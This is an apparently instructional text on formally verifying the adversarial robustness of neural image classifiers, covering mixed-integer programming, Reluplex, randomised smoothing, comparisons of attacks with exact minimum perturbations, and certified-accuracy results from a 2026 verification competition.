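An exact, or complete, verifier will eventually either prove an input safe or produce an adversarial example. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a switch a that can only be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy four conditions:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

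When a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Together, the four conditions describe the ReLU exactly. An optimisation program searches all switch settings and allowed inputs for a combination that gives a wrong class the highest score. If it proves that none exists, the input is safe.

Satisfiability solvers also give the same guarantee. Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, encodes the network as a set of linear equations and ReLU conditions, then searches for an input that satisfies them all and changes the predicted class. Repeating this in a binary search over ε gives the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation to any chosen precision.

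In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations. Tjeng and colleagues reduce this number by first computing bounds, starting with interval arithmetic, to find neurons that can't change sign within ε. On a network of 4,804 ReLUs trained to make proofs easy, an average of 121 were unstable at ε = 0.1, and each image took 3.5 seconds. With adversarial training on the same architecture, 546 were unstable and each image took 136 seconds. A network with 107,496 ReLUs needed only 15 seconds per image because it was also trained to make proofs easy, so the total number of neurons is a poor guide to verification time.

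### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons by certifying a different classifier built from it. To classify an image, the smoothed network adds random Gaussian noise to many copies, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common class. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so a large majority can't suddenly disappear. If the original network gives the right class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the smoothed network's answer stays right for every L2 change smaller than

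σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The evaluator estimates p from a sample, so she uses a cautious lower limit. If the original network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, she can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it classifies all of 100,000 copies correctly, the radius is 0.95. At this confidence level, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and computing it may take 100,000 passes through the network.

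The method works on networks of any size, but it certifies the smoothed classifier, not the original network. An evaluator who wants upper and lower curves for the same classifier therefore has to attack the smoothed version. The method also suits L2 much better than L∞. An L∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74. To certify that distance with σ = 0.25, the original network would have to be wrong on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise increases the certified radius but makes the images harder to classify.

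### Testing attacks against exact answers

Scionis and colleagues score attacks with an index that compares them only with other attacks. On small networks, exact search can find the true smallest adversarial change, which attacks can be compared with instead.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the smallest adversarial changes for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy, and for an adversarially trained copy. For each of ten images, they targeted all nine wrong classes, giving 90 cases per network. They found a first adversarial example with the Carlini-Wagner attack, then used the verifier Reluplex to search for smaller changes until they had the minimum to within 0.001. The table gives average L∞ changes for the cases that finished.

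| Network | Cases finished | Found by the attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The exact search improved on the attack by an average of about 11.6% on both networks, and often by 30% or 40%, because the attack had stopped at a local minimum. Taking random steps before the attack didn't help much, but after a small step towards the exact answer, the attack converged directly to it. Restarts may therefore fail to correct this error even on a very simple network.

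Exact search finished on both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. In those, adversarial training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper also calls this a 423% improvement, but that is the ratio, and the increase is 323%.) The attack alone gave 0.042 and 0.180, a factor of 4.3, so its errors on the two networks nearly cancelled out in the ratio. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the smallest change, by 12.8% on average.

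The ratio of 4.2 is proven for those 35 cases but is probably too high for the other 55, because the solver tended to finish on the ordinary network when the adversarial change was small. Over all 90 cases, the changes found by the attack averaged 0.063 and 0.219, a ratio of only 3.5.

Tjeng and colleagues measured exact robust accuracy on the full MNIST test set. The next table gives their results, converted from error rates to accuracy, for four networks with the same architecture. Each network was trained to be provably robust at the L∞ limit used to test it.

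| ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | PGD's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 points |

At ε = 0.1, PGD's count of images with adversarial examples was within 27 of the true count, out of 10,000 images. At ε = 0.4, it missed adversarial examples for almost a thousand. The later attacks in AutoAttack would probably miss fewer, but the table shows that a standard attack can be nearly exact at one ε and badly wrong at another, even when no defence was designed to make it fail.

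PGD mostly missed images whose smallest adversarial change was close to ε. Adversarial examples fill less of the allowed region around these images than around images with a much smaller minimum change, so a random start is less likely to lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside ε. An evaluator can partly guard against this by also attacking at a slightly larger ε and measuring the size of the changes that succeed, since some may fit within the original limit.

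### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the accuracy that the best networks keep under attack. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen supplied seven-layer convolutional networks trained to make their robustness easier to prove. He ran the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column shows the highest possible true accuracy, which counts the undecided images as robust along with the certified ones.

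| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.6% to 35.9% |

Other methods reach higher certified accuracies than these at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear state of the art. These methods restrict how quickly a network's outputs can change as its input changes, so if the top class leads the second by a large enough margin, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction.

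The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 38 points more than the standard network's certified accuracy. The two figures belong to different networks, so this gap doesn't measure how much AutoAttack overestimates robustness. For the standard network, the upper and lower bounds differ by 1.3 points. Most of the 38 points must therefore come from differences between the networks or from the lack of proofs for the adversarially trained one. Training for provability greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, 43% of which the standard network misclassifies.

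Certified accuracy can also be low because a network is hard to analyse. Tjeng and colleagues could place the true accuracy of one small MNIST network only between 69.2% and 85.6% at ε = 0.1. They then set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero. Clean accuracy fell by 0.04 points, and the range narrowed to between 81.7% and 85.0%. The original network was probably about as robust as the simplified one, even though its certified accuracy was 12.5 points lower.

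Proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a prediction very close to the decision boundary can differ between the proof and the running network. Ladner and colleagues counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for another leading program. Claimed proofs of safety are hard to check, unlike claimed adversarial examples, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Meanwhile, an evaluator can attack the inputs that were verified as safe, and any successful attack exposes an error.

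### Ordering two networks with certainty

An attack on one network and a proof for another can establish which is more robust, whereas two attack curves can't. Suppose an attack reduces a baseline's accuracy to 5% at ε = 8/255, and a verifier proves that a hardened network is right on 38% of the same images at the same ε. The baseline's true robust accuracy is at most 5% and the hardened network's is at least 38%, so no future attack can reverse their order on those images. The evaluator doesn't need to verify the baseline, which helps because ordinary networks are usually hard to verify and easy to attack.

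This proof also shows that the hardened network is at least 38% accurate at every ε below 8/255. If the baseline's measured accuracy has already fallen below 38% at 1/255, the hardened network is certain to be more accurate than the baseline from 1/255 to 8/255. The evaluator needs new bounds to compare them outside that range. Conclusions about other images are still subject to sampling error.

Five of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested at ε = 0.1 show both outcomes.

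| Network and training | Accuracy under PGD | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, for provability | 97.38% | 97.26% to 97.27% |
| Small convolutional, for provability | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 90.97% | 90.26% |
| One hidden layer, for provability | 88.49% | 69.19% to 85.64% |

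The ranges of the two small convolutional networks overlap, so either could be more robust. In every other pair, it is certain which network is more robust. Exact search determined this for the two convolutional networks trained for provability. Their order was uncertain before this work because an earlier verifier had proved only 95.55% accuracy for the large one, while the small one kept 95.89% under PGD.

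The ranges of possible robust accuracy for the competition's standard and wide CIFAR-10 networks overlap at both values of ε, so their certified accuracies don't establish which is more robust. The figures given here also don't prove that the network of Bartoldson and colleagues is more robust than the standard one at 8/255, which would require a certified accuracy above 36.8% for the Bartoldson network. To reverse the order, an attack would have to fool that network on roughly another 37% of the test images. This is unlikely after AutoAttack, but no proof rules it out.

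### Why large networks are often out of reach

Larger networks usually have more unstable neurons, deeper ones have looser bounds, and a larger ε makes both problems worse. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each, proving 127 safe and finding adversarial examples for 33. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this test and left out images that a basic bound method could verify, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher. But the networks had been trained with such bounds, which makes them easier to verify than most.

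The size of the network a verifier can process means little unless the size of the allowed change is also given. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network common in image recognition, had only two or three layers and were tested with changes of just 1/255. Its tests also include VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of those tests alter only a single pixel.

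Computing time also limits how many images can be checked. Kaulen's runs on six networks, including two for Tiny ImageNet, left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. Those cases alone would take 35 days if run one after another at 1,000 seconds each. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used machines with four H100 graphics processors each to compute certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

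Carlini, Katz and colleagues suggest applying a defence meant for large networks to one small enough to verify. If the defence fails there, it will probably fail on larger networks too. Success is weaker evidence, because a method that works on a small digit classifier may not work on a large network for photographs. The evaluator can also verify the large network at a much smaller ε. This gives a lower bound for the start of the curve, but the rest of the curve still relies on attacks.
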